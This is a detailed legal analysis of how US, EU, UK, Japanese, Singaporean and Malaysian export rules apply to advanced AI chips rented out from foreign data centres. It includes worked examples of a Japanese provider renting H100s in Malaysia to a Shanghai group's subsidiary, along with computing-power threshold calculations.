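An ordinary memory chip is not powerful enough for paragraph (h), so a foreign factory can usually sell it without that rule applying. But if the factory knows that the chip will go into a supercomputer in Shanghai, or that the buyer is a company with a footnote 4 designation, the chip can become subject to the EAR. All three versions require broadly the same link to US technology.

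Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that in October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List and gave them footnote 4. Factories making chips for them then needed a BIS licence to send them the finished chips, even if the factories were outside the United States.

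The Entity List version is hard to apply to rented chips. If the Shanghai parent were on the list and its subsidiary rented less powerful chips in Malaysia, BIS would have to argue, despite its 2009 position, that a cloud customer is an end user of the hardware and therefore a party to the transaction. The argument matters less for H100s, because paragraph (h) already puts them under US jurisdiction whoever rents them.

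### From Huawei to the whole world

The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) already extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made direct products of US technology and to certain products of foreign plants. In 2020 BIS used this jurisdiction against one company, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer Huawei. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* lists the focus on a specific entity among the new features.

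Huawei designed its own chips but needed factories elsewhere to make the most advanced ones. Those factories used US equipment, so BIS could require a licence for what they made for Huawei. *General Prohibition No. 3*, BIS guidance on the rule, gave manufacturers four yes-or-no questions about products made with US-derived equipment, including whether they knew the item was destined for a company marked with footnote 1 on the Entity List, as Huawei was. The rule did not cover the same chip if it was made for a customer without that footnote.

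In October 2022, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule beyond named companies to a whole category of chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that manufacturers outside the United States make many advanced chips using US software, technology or tools. A control limited to American-made goods would have missed these chips. BIS therefore created the advanced-computing and supercomputer versions of the rule, aimed at China, and expanded the Entity List version.

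The October 2023 rules changed the performance thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries that raise security or missile-proliferation concerns. BIS also tightened controls on companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operated.

As of November 2024, the destination test in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* was still much narrower. A chip met the test if it was going to a country in one of the listed groups, apart from certain partners, or to a company anywhere in the world headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

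Malaysia was not in those groups, and the provider in the example is Japanese. If H100s made in Taiwan had been shipped directly to the provider in Malaysia in November 2024, they would probably not have been subject to the EAR under paragraph (h). The Shanghai company would have mattered only if it or its subsidiary was a party to a transaction involving the chips. The provider had a good argument that a cloud customer was not a party to one.

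In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips going to any destination. It extended the destination test in paragraph (h) to cover every destination too. BIS did this partly because of credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy the chips.

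The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It did not immediately remove the text, so companies did not know which parts still applied. For example, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), it was unclear whether BIS had also suspended an older licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies, because the rule had moved that requirement to a different section. BIS later said that it had not suspended it.

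The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement. But it kept the worldwide destination test, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development. The United States now claims jurisdiction over these chips everywhere but requires licences only for some destinations, companies and uses.

When BIS decided to restrict shipments to Malaysia, it did not also have to extend the FDPR to Malaysia, because chips going there already met the destination test. The rule allows the Commerce Secretary, in consultation with other officials, to add more countries in the same way. A provider that needs no licence today for a data centre in another country may therefore need one next year.

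### Why a sale does not end US jurisdiction

The EAR attach their restrictions to the item, so selling a chip does not end restrictions that apply because of how it was made. Their definitions of reexport and in-country transfer are not limited to US companies or to the first buyer. Under patent law, by contrast, a patent holder that has sold a product generally can no longer use the patent to control what later buyers do with it.

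If the Japanese provider sells its 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian company, that in-country transfer needs a US licence under the November rule, even though both companies are foreign and the chips do not move. If the buyer's ultimate parent were American, the exemption for US-headquartered companies could apply, but it would require a report to BIS.

US export controls can apply when a chip's use changes, even if the chip isn't sold. According to Morrison Foerster, the new end-use control on data centres covers such a change even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export.

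Under the older version of paragraph (h), US jurisdiction over a chip could change with its destination. A Taiwanese-made H100 might be outside that jurisdiction on its way to Malaysia, then become subject to it when someone tried to send it on to China. The worldwide test has removed that gap for new shipments.

Chips that reached Malaysia before January 2025 are a harder case. If the owner sells or moves them now, the new transaction has a destination, and the current test is easy to apply. If they stay in the same racks and only their use changes, they are less clearly "destined" anywhere. BIS could say that their destination is Malaysia. The owner could answer that they arrived there in 2024, when the rule did not cover the shipment. BIS has the better reading if it treats every change of use as a new transaction, but the wording fits goods in transit better than goods already delivered.

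BIS can also reach hardware that is not being moved, by controlling the software keys needed to use it. Since December 2024 the EAR have expressly stated that a key that allows or renews the use of hardware needs the same level of authorisation as the hardware. If BIS imposes a new licence requirement on the hardware, later keys need a licence too. A data centre that depends on renewable keys could therefore need US permission to keep using equipment it already owns. The provision probably does not cover a cloud customer's password, because it concerns software licence keys, and BIS's main example was keys for chip-design tools.

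Later owners may find it difficult to tell whether a chip is subject to the EAR. An H100 is easy to recognise, but a buyer of the Tokyo company's chip cannot tell by looking at it which machines the Korean factory used. BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to state that an item would be subject to the EAR under one of these rules. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not consider it a substitute for the buyer's own checks. BIS can also notify a company directly that a foreign-made item is covered.

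### What a chip would have to lack

A powerful AI chip is outside US jurisdiction only if it is made abroad, stays out of the United States, and has controlled US content below the de minimis limit. Also, neither the chip nor the essential equipment used to make it can be a direct product of listed US technology or software.

The equipment requirement is the hardest to satisfy because it also covers work done after the silicon leaves the fabrication plant. BIS notes, in connection with the rules on chip-making equipment, that producing a chip includes assembly, testing and packaging. A manufacturer could remove every US-derived machine from its production line and still fail the requirement because a packaging company tested the chips on such a machine.

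A sufficiently powerful AI chip made in Shanghai with US-derived equipment is subject to the EAR, just like the one from South Korea. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in breach of US export rules and that using them could lead to penalties. A provider in Malaysia therefore can't assume that replacing Nvidia hardware with Huawei's will free it from US law.

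This jurisdiction has limited practical effect inside China, where the maker, the buyer and the data centre may all be beyond BIS's reach. It has more effect on a foreign provider that also wants to buy Nvidia chips or do business in the United States.

China could avoid the FDPR by making its own chip-making equipment as well as its own chips. The rule will no longer apply to advanced chips that Chinese factories make without US-derived machines or technology, which gives manufacturers a reason to stop using them. BIS describes China's goal as an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry, and BIS controls chip-making equipment partly to prevent this.

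There is only indirect evidence on how many advanced AI chips already fall outside the rule. Probably few of the chips in the big public clouds do, because most are made in Taiwan, where the advanced factories use US equipment. The survey by Hawkins and colleagues also suggests the number is small, since at most three of the Chinese-run AI hubs it found outside China relied entirely on suppliers other than Nvidia.

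The rule may cover even those three, since their chips could have been made in China on US-derived machines. The survey also covers only nine providers and gives no chip counts, so it is a poor guide to data centres inside China, where Chinese-made chips are most likely to be common. A proper count would require production figures for each type of chip and a list of the equipment used to make it, and manufacturers have little reason to publish the equipment lists.

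## When do the customer's location and headquarters decide?

Under US chip controls, the location of a customer's headquarters can determine whether a chip needs a licence, but where the customer logs in hardly matters. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. In November 2026, BIS extended this headquarters test to companies that only rent the chips.

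### Why BIS looks to the headquarters

A Shanghai company can avoid a control based on destination by ordering chips through a subsidiary in a country to which chips can be exported without a licence. The control does not cover the order because the chips never go to China.

BIS introduced the headquarters test on 17 November 2023 as an end-user control, which is a licence requirement that depends on who receives an item. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, ended the uncertainty that the AI Diffusion Rule had caused and confirmed that the test applies to every destination outside the United States. Sending H100s to the Shanghai group's Singapore subsidiary therefore needs a licence, as would sending them to a Tokyo subsidiary, although an ordinary Japanese buyer could receive them without one.

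A company can meet the test through its own headquarters or through its ultimate parent's. Suppose a German carmaker sets up a subsidiary in Shanghai. The subsidiary is a separate company with its head office in China, so it probably meets the test despite its German parent. If the carmaker opened a branch office there without forming a company, any customer contract would be with the German carmaker itself, and the test would probably not apply. (Chips shipped to the branch would still need a licence because they were going to China.)

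The test also covers many companies that nobody in the debate is worried about, treating a Cambodian bank's London office the same way as a Shanghai AI company. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 countries in group D:5 as of January 2025, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Cambodia, Lebanon and Nicaragua.

For remote access, physical location would be an even weaker basis than it is for shipments. It could mean the country where an engineer is sitting, where the connection appears to come from, or where the contracting subsidiary has its registered office. A customer can change all of these cheaply, with a plane ticket, a virtual private network or a new subsidiary, but moving the headquarters of a whole corporate group is much harder.

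The disadvantage is that a provider can see roughly where a connection comes from but not who owns the customer, and ownership may run through holding companies in several countries. In the November rule, BIS tells data centres, foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country.

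That wording is broader than the test itself. A start-up with its headquarters in Singapore and no parent company does not, on its face, meet the test, even if several Chinese individuals together hold 60 per cent of its shares. But a provider that follows BIS's instructions will discover the Chinese ownership and then have to judge whether the company really runs its business from Singapore.

Under the May guidance, bona fide data centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice". According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, this extends to data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Chinese cloud companies with Nvidia hardware abroad probably benefited most, though any new shipment to them needed a licence.

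### From buying to renting

Until November 2026, the test meant that the Singapore subsidiary in the example service needed a US licence to buy 1,000 H100s but could rent the same chips from the Japanese provider without one. BIS describes its new control on rented computing power as "a logical extension of existing controls". When it announced the rule, it said the aim was to align the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments (BIS 2026).

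The November rule is an interim final rule, so it applies before the public has commented on it. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where most laws would use "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology. It covers the same chips as before.

BIS created two separate licence requirements, and a single shipment can fall under both. The data-centre control, in the new section 744.24 of the EAR, covers chips for data centres whose customers meet the headquarters test. The five-country requirement, an amendment to section 742.6, covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

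The data-centre control requires a licence when these conditions all hold:

- Somebody exports, reexports or transfers in-country an advanced chip, a computer that contains one, or related software or technology.
- That person knows, at the time, that the item is for a data centre that will give computing power to companies that meet the headquarters test.
- The computing power exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP.

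The data centre can be in any foreign country, and it can provide access directly or indirectly, "to or for" the company concerned. The control could still apply if the Shanghai group rented through a Singapore reseller or paid a contractor in Jakarta to train a model on its behalf. According to Morrison Foerster, the control does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package alongside the processor, when that memory is a separate product.

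### What exactly needs the licence

Because of the rental, BIS requires a licence to move the chip or change its use, but the rental itself does not need one. If the example service's H100s left a factory in Taiwan today, the company shipping them would need a licence, but the Singapore subsidiary would not need one to open an account or start a training run.

This device keeps the rule within BIS's existing powers and leaves the advisory opinion of 2009 formally in place.

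Only the shipper's knowledge at the time of the transaction matters. Since awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, a supplier cannot protect itself by avoiding the question. But suppose a supplier makes proper enquiries and delivers 1,000 H100s to the Japanese provider in March, when the provider plans to rent them to Japanese universities. In June the universities withdraw and the provider signs a contract with the Shanghai group. The supplier had no knowledge of this in March, so it has not broken the rule.

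BIS treats the new use as a separate regulated event. If, after the original export, a data centre starts providing significant computing power to customers who meet the headquarters test, BIS requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to get a licence. In the June example, the Japanese provider both owns and runs the machines, so it would have to apply. Where one company owns the chips and another runs them, they would be wise to agree in their contract which of them will apply.

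The rule also excludes the de minimis exemption, which could otherwise have let some systems escape it. Suppose a foreign manufacturer builds a $100 million computing system containing $8 million of chips made in an American factory. The controlled US content is 8 per cent, below the usual limit of 25 per cent. Under Morrison Foerster's reading, nobody can rely on that limit if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of the prohibited end use. The exclusion matters mainly for chips made in American factories, since the foreign direct product rule already covers H100s.

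### How many chips reach the threshold?

The H100's TPP of about 15,800 comes from Nvidia's published performance figures. For the version that fits into purpose-built AI servers, known as SXM, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. The EAR use the rate without sparsity, which is half as high:

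3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

At 15,832 TPP per H100, a customer needs 758 chips to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. AI servers usually hold eight of these chips, so in practice a customer crosses the threshold at 95 servers, or 760 chips. As a rough check, Perkins Coie equates 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip, which also puts the threshold at about 760 chips.

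Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers, as the same calculation shows:

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of operations per second × bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, PCIe card version | 1,513 × 8 | 12,104 | 992 |
| H100 SXM and H200 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 × 8 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 (per processor) | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

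The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because its advantage is its memory, which TPP does not measure. The 1,000 H100s in the example service total about 15.8 million TPP, 32 per cent over the threshold. If they were the slower PCIe cards, the total would be 12.1 million, and removing nine would bring the service under the threshold.

BIS wants to restrict computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models, but aggregate TPP measures only how fast a group of chips can work, not how long the customer keeps them. A company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays under the threshold with 9,000 chip-months of computing, while one that rents 1,500 for a month exceeds it with 1,500 chip-months. A limit on speed is therefore a poorer guide to how large a model the customer can train, but it is easier to administer because a provider knows before the work begins how many chips it has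 assigned.

The threshold is nonetheless low compared with the trade that BIS is trying to control. According to reports IAPS cites, Chinese customers may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, more than 880 times the threshold.

### Whose chips count towards it?

Two unrelated Shanghai companies might each rent 500 H100s in the same Malaysian data centre, giving them about 7.9 million TPP each and 15.8 million together. BIS describes the control in one place as covering access for "an entity" that meets the headquarters test, and in others as covering computing power supplied to "companies". Read literally, the singular would leave each customer below the threshold, while the plural would count them together and put the data centre above it. A cautious provider will use the combined figure. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how computing power is added up as key issues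 for companies to raise in their comments.

The threshold also applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centres". These are facilities that their operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the links are purely digital. Suppose the Japanese provider kept 400 H100s in Malaysia (about 6.3 million TPP) and 600 in Osaka (about 9.5 million). If it offered them to the Shanghai group as one pool, the two sites could count as linked, and the total would again be 15.8 million.

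A large cloud company has good commercial reasons to link its sites, since it can then move work to wherever chips are idle. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping separate computing power for customers who meet the headquarters test. That would make compliance easier, but operators would lose some of the flexibility that makes cloud computing cheap.

Separation also helps because, as BIS words the control, the threshold applies to what the data centre supplies to the customers concerned, whatever the size of the individual shipment. If the Japanese provider were already renting 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai group and ordered another 16 for the same data centre to serve a Malaysian hospital, the shipper might need a licence for those 16 as well.

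### Exemptions, review and the February deadline

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops use to choose which products to display and social media companies use to choose which posts to show. It reasoned that these functions do not pose the same national security threat. A Shanghai retailer could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to improve its product suggestions without bringing the data centre under the control.

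The exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, which the provider often can't observe. A customer can switch an H100 from ranking products to training a language model without having to tell anyone. The provider could restrict the use by contract and ask for evidence of the workload. If it learned that the retailer had started training a language model, it would probably need a licence for the new use.

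For services that are not exempt, BIS will consider licence applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal. Under the policy BIS adopted in January 2026, the Singapore subsidiary still faced a presumption of refusal if it tried to buy advanced chips. But a supplier that wants to send the same chips to the Japanese provider, for rental to that subsidiary, gets case-by-case review under the data-centre control. Treating renting differently from buying makes some sense, because a provider can end a rental.

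Data centres that served such customers before the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Counting from 19 November 2026, the period ends on 17 February 2027. After that, an unlicensed provider will "face future export restrictions". Shipments that were already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.

### The licence for five countries

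The five-country requirement is based on the risk of diversion and does not depend on the cloud customer. The 12 million TPP threshold applies only to the data-centre control, so a supplier may need a licence to send even a few servers to Malaysia.

The headquarters test also applies in reverse, exempting recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. The exemption requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption depends on the recipient's nationality, so an American exporter selling to the Japanese provider does not qualify.

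A provider that builds a data centre for a single large tenant may want to argue about who the recipient is. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". If the Japanese provider installed chips in Malaysia for an American AI company, it could avoid needing a licence by showing that its tenant was the end user. But when renting to the Shanghai group, the same provider would prefer to argue that a cloud customer is not the hardware's end user. BIS would be inconsistent in the opposite direction if it treated tenants as end users only when that led to a licence requirement.

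The five-country requirement also covers in-country transfers. If every new cloud tenant counted as a change of end use, the Japanese provider would need a US licence each time a Malaysian shop replaced a Malaysian bank on its servers. BIS almost certainly does not intend this, and it can avoid the result by treating "running a cloud service" as a single, continuing use until customers who meet the headquarters test take more than 12 million TPP. But the new tenant might do the same kind of work as the old one and differ only in where it is headquartered. A provider could then reasonably object that a change of customer is not a change of use.

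### The example service under both requirements

If the Japanese provider ordered its 1,000 H100s today for the Shanghai group's subsidiary, the shipment would trigger both requirements. The chips would go to Malaysia for a non-American company, and they would give a customer with a Chinese parent more than 12 million TPP. The following table changes one fact at a time, assuming that no other customer of the data centre meets the headquarters test.

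| Change to the example | Five-country licence? | Data-centre licence? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The provider has its headquarters in the United States | No, if the shipper reports | Yes |
| The data centre is in Osaka | No | Yes |
| The order is for 700 chips | Yes | No (11.1 million TPP) |
| The customer's ultimate parent is in Singapore | Yes | No |
| The customer signs through a Dubai subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
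| The customer runs only a commercial recommender system | Yes | No |

The customer's location never changes the answer. Singapore is on the list of five countries only as a destination for chips, so the subsidiary's address there is irrelevant while the chips are in Malaysia. The customer's headquarters, the data centre's location and the provider's headquarters all matter. In each case, US jurisdiction also depends on US law's connection to the chip.

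The data-centre control applies even if the provider is American. If a US cloud company rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to the Shanghai group, it wouldn't need the five-country licence, but the chips would still require a licence under section 744.24.

### The dispute over existing services

The most serious legal objection concerns services that began before the rule. BIS makes assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that companies meeting the headquarters test could access remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

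A provider whose service had not changed would have a good case. Suppose the Japanese provider received its H100s in Malaysia in 2024 and has rented them to the Shanghai group ever since. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, US export controls before the new rule did not bar data centres from providing such access. BIS's letters of 2009 and 2014 supported that view, and the provider relied on them. On 19 November it neither shipped a chip nor changed a chip's use, so it is hard to identify the transfer for which it now needs a licence.

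BIS could answer that the older headquarters test already covered some of these arrangements. The May guidance required a licence for chips "for entities" with a Chinese headquarters. If a provider bought chips specifically to fill an order from a Shanghai company, the chips were arguably for that company from the start. On this argument, the supplier should have obtained a licence, and the provider has been running unlicensed hardware.

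The wording of the earlier rules makes that argument difficult. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* explained, in a note to the foreign direct product rule, that the headquarters condition applied when a company was a party to the transaction, such as a purchaser, consignee or end user. A cloud customer is not a purchaser or consignee of the hardware, and BIS had for years described such customers as buyers of a service. BIS also presents section 744.24 as a new control, which would have been much less necessary if the old rules had already covered rentals.

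BIS may be able to avoid this argument through its choice of sanction. A provider that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions", which BIS can impose without proving that the past rental was illegal. It has wide discretion over licences for new chips, and can also require licences where none were needed before. The Japanese provider could test BIS's position by continuing its existing service and accepting that it might get no more Nvidia hardware. Few cloud companies could take that risk, since they must replace their chips every few years to stay competitive.

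BIS has much clearer authority over new shipments, which its existing powers plainly cover. Its authority over new customers for chips already shipped falls somewhere in between, because it depends on whether a change of tenant is a change of end use.

### Objections to the choice of countries and the procedure

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for not setting out its evidence country by country. BIS also does not show how much of the diversion problem the new licences would solve and how much better enforcement of the existing rules could solve. The article mentions the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over possible export violations, but the rule does not name the company. Even if it did, one suspected case in Singapore would be weak evidence about Brazil.

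Companies can't judge which country might be next without knowing the criteria that put Brazil on the list and left off other countries with large data centres. BIS could reply that it can't publish intelligence about smuggling, and that requiring licences helps it gather information because applicants must disclose who will receive the chips. Those are reasonable grounds for requiring licences somewhere, but they don't explain the choice of Brazil over the other countries.

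The exemption for American recipients also puts a Japanese cloud company at a disadvantage against its US competitors in Malaysia, because it has to wait for a licence to receive its chips. BIS has a security argument for this, since it can more easily investigate and punish a company whose headquarters is under the jurisdiction of American courts. But a Japanese company with a clean record may object to being treated as a greater risk than every American one.

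Others have criticised how the government made the rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to act without prior notice and comment. Advance notice would have let companies rush chips to the five countries before the licence requirement began, which is a fair reason for secrecy. Secrecy was less clearly necessary for the details of the threshold or of linked data centres, where comments from providers might have removed some ambiguities.

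The announcement also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS's licensing officers will have to interpret terms that other officials chose, though the rule's authorship does not make it invalid.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the Commerce Department's rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), calling it an important step towards closing gaps that China had exploited for years.

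Much will depend on governments that had no part in writing the US rules. BIS says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. Malaysia could therefore lose access to American chips because of what a Japanese provider's customers do in a Malaysian data centre, even if nobody there has broken Malaysian law.

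## What can the state where the data centre stands require?

A state may regulate what people and companies do on its territory, whatever their nationality. Lawyers call this territorial jurisdiction, and it is the least disputed basis for a law. The Japanese provider in the example service must obey Malaysian building, tax and labour law. It would also have to report who rents its 1,000 H100s if Malaysia ordered it to.

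The host state, where the data centre stands, could require a licence to rent out the chips. It wouldn't need to know which machines made them or wait until somebody moves them, whereas BIS has to attach its conditions to a shipment or a change of use. The export laws of the EU, the UK, Japan, Singapore and Malaysia don't license rentals, because they mainly control what leaves the territory and a rented chip stays where it is.

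| Law | Chips leaving the territory | Controlled software or technology made available to someone abroad | Rental of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Covered if listed, or if meant for certain weapons or military uses | Covered | Not covered by itself |
| UK | As in the EU | Covered | Not covered by itself |
| Japan | Covered if controlled | Covered, as are transfers to non-residents inside Japan | Not covered by itself |
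| Singapore | Covered if listed, or if meant for weapons of mass destruction | Covered | No express control |
| Malaysia | Covered if listed; the scope for AI chips is unclear | Covered | No express control |

### The EU and the UK

The EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) applies in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. Article 2 defines exports to include sending software or technology out of the EU electronically and "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU. The same phrase appeared in the regulation's 2009 predecessor. Tauwhare, a lawyer at Dechert and former head of export controls policy at the British Foreign Office, analysed it there in *Cloud Computing: Export Controls and Sanctions* (2015).

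Under this wording, a company can export something without sending it. Suppose an engineer in Munich saves controlled chip-design files on a server in Frankfurt, and a colleague in Shanghai has the password. On Tauwhare's reading, the company needs a licence before the engineer saves the files. If the colleague needs individual permission to access the server, the company needs the licence only before it gives that permission. It makes no difference who owns the server or that both people work for the same company.

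A Shanghai company that rents H100s in Frankfurt receives processing capacity, which is neither software nor "technology". EU law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a product. In a guide for its cloud customers, Microsoft (2022) concludes that using a cloud service for computing capacity is not by itself subject to American, EU, British or Japanese export controls.

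For the EU and the UK, that conclusion is based on the wording of the rules and on industry practice. Microsoft acknowledges that neither had issued guidance like BIS's advisory opinions, and that many exporters read the European rules in line with those opinions. Microsoft sells cloud services and benefits from that reading, but the wording supports it. A national licensing authority that wanted to control rentals would have to explain which software or technology the provider had made available.

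Software as a service is harder to classify. Suppose a provider in Frankfurt installs a controlled program on its own server and lets a customer in Shanghai run it without downloading a copy. BIS decided in 2014 that such a customer does not receive an export of the software. The EU definition does not mention downloading, so whether this is an export depends on whether the provider has made the program available or only its output. Tauwhare describes the control as covering access to software by someone overseas, which favours the stricter reading, that the program has been made available. If that is right, a European provider needs a licence for a service that an American provider can offer without a licence.

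The regulation places the duty on whoever decides to make the software or technology available. Tauwhare takes this to be the cloud user in most cases, and compares the provider to a freight company carrying somebody else's goods. But when the provider chooses the program and offers it to customers, the provider makes that decision.

After leaving the EU, the UK kept a broadly similar version of the regulation in its own law. Tauwhare explains that under British controls it doesn't matter where a company stores its controlled technology, provided that adequate measures keep unauthorised foreigners out. The controls can also apply to a transfer within the UK if the person making it knows that the item will be used for weapons of mass destruction abroad, so a London company could need a licence to give software to a visiting engineer. This control still requires the transfer of an item, and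 no item is transferred when a customer rents a chip.

Microsoft notes that EU and UK export rules generally do not control reexports once the hardware has left, although a licensing authority can attach conditions on them to the original licence. If a provider lawfully moved its H100s from Frankfurt to Malaysia, BIS would still regulate them there, but Germany usually would not. Sanctions are a separate body of law and can restrict services directly, as the EU's bans on certain services to Russia do.

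### Japan and Singapore

Japan regulates exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which also covers transfers of controlled technology to "non-residents", even inside Japan. According to Microsoft, non-residents include foreign companies abroad and Japanese people who have settled in another country. If the Japanese provider kept its H100s in Osaka and gave a controlled technical manual to engineers visiting there from the Singapore subsidiary, it could need a licence.

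Japanese law also counts technical guidance, training and consulting as technology. A provider that only supplies machines and a login therefore faces less legal risk than one whose staff teach the customer how to use the machines for a controlled purpose. Like the EU and the UK, Japan does not generally regulate reexports.

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers the export, transhipment and transit of listed goods. It also covers unlisted goods meant for weapons of mass destruction, and the electronic transfer of listed technology to someone abroad. The Act does not name renting out computing power as a controlled activity.

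In the example service, the host state is Malaysia and the customer is the subsidiary in Singapore, so Singapore's law applies to what the subsidiary sends. The subsidiary could need a Singapore permit to upload listed technology to the rented machines in Malaysia, but it would not need one for ordinary text used to train a language model.

### What Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act covers

Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), which became the Strategic Trade Act, defines exporting as either taking "items" out of the country, directly or through somebody else, or transmitting "technology by any means to a destination outside Malaysia". The Strategic Trade Secretariat's *Intangible Technology Transfer (ITT) Guideline* (2019) keeps both definitions and adds that a company can transfer technology by "providing access to electronic files".

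"Items" are goods and technology, and "technology" is information and data for the design, development, production or use of another item, including software. Computing time fits neither category. The chips are goods, but they have not left Malaysia.

One clause of the bill applies the law to people abroad who transmit listed technology using equipment "located in Malaysia", or who route it through such equipment, which fits data centres especially well. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary stored listed missile software on the machines it rents in Malaysia and an engineer in Shanghai downloaded it. Malaysia could prosecute them if they had no permit, even though neither was in the country. Tauwhare warns European companies that storing technology even briefly on a foreign server may bring it under that country's export law.

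The Malaysian Act's main purpose is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, in line with a UN Security Council resolution. US chip controls have a much wider aim. A Shanghai company that trains a commercial chatbot in Malaysia may therefore do what BIS wants to prevent without raising any of the concerns behind the Act.

### The July 2025 permit for AI chips

According to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry announced on 14 July 2025 that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a Strategic Trade Permit, effective immediately.

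The directive behind the announcement is broader than the announcement because it covers advanced AI chips from any country, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025). It is also narrower, because exporters have to notify the authorities only if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips may be used for a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as activity that supports weapons of mass destruction, or dealings with people engaged in such activity.

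The duty is narrower because the government issued the directive under section 12 of the Act, a catch-all for goods that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also describes this power as depending on knowledge or reasonable belief about a weapons link.

When the duty applies, the exporter must submit an assessment form at least 30 days before the shipment. The Strategic Trade Secretariat then decides whether a permit is needed. A company that knowingly fails to notify faces a fine of up to RM20 million, or about US$5 million.

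Suppose the Japanese provider wants to ship its used H100s from Malaysia to a Shanghai online shop and has no reason to suspect a weapons link. Under the ministry's announcement, it needs a permit. Under Rahmat Lim & Partners' reading of the directive, it does not even have to give notice. The law firm has the better legal argument, because a press statement cannot remove a condition from the Act. But the firm notes that the ministry might demand notice in every case, so a cautious exporter would probably notify anyway.

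A year later Malaysia reported the measure to the World Trade Organization, which published it as *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). The entry describes "non-automatic licensing", meaning the authority may refuse a permit, and still classes advanced AI chips as unlisted goods. Malaysia could end the uncertainty by listing the chips, which the bill lets the minister do by order. Every export of the chips would then need a permit, whatever the exporter knew. The penalties would also rise, since the bill set a minimum fine of RM20 million for a company that knowingly exported a listed dual-use item without a permit.

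### Malaysian law and the example service

The main steps in the example service have these results under Malaysian export law:

| Step | Malaysian requirement |
|---|---|
| A supplier ships the H100s from Taiwan to Malaysia | None, because the chips are entering the country |
| The Japanese provider rents them to the Singapore subsidiary | None |
| The subsidiary uploads its code and training data | None, because they are entering the country |
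| The subsidiary downloads the trained model | A permit if the model counts as listed technology; otherwise probably none, unless there is a weapons link |
| The provider sells the chips to a Malaysian company | None, because they stay in the country |
| The provider ships the chips to Shanghai | Notice if it suspects a weapons link; a permit in every case according to the ministry's announcement |

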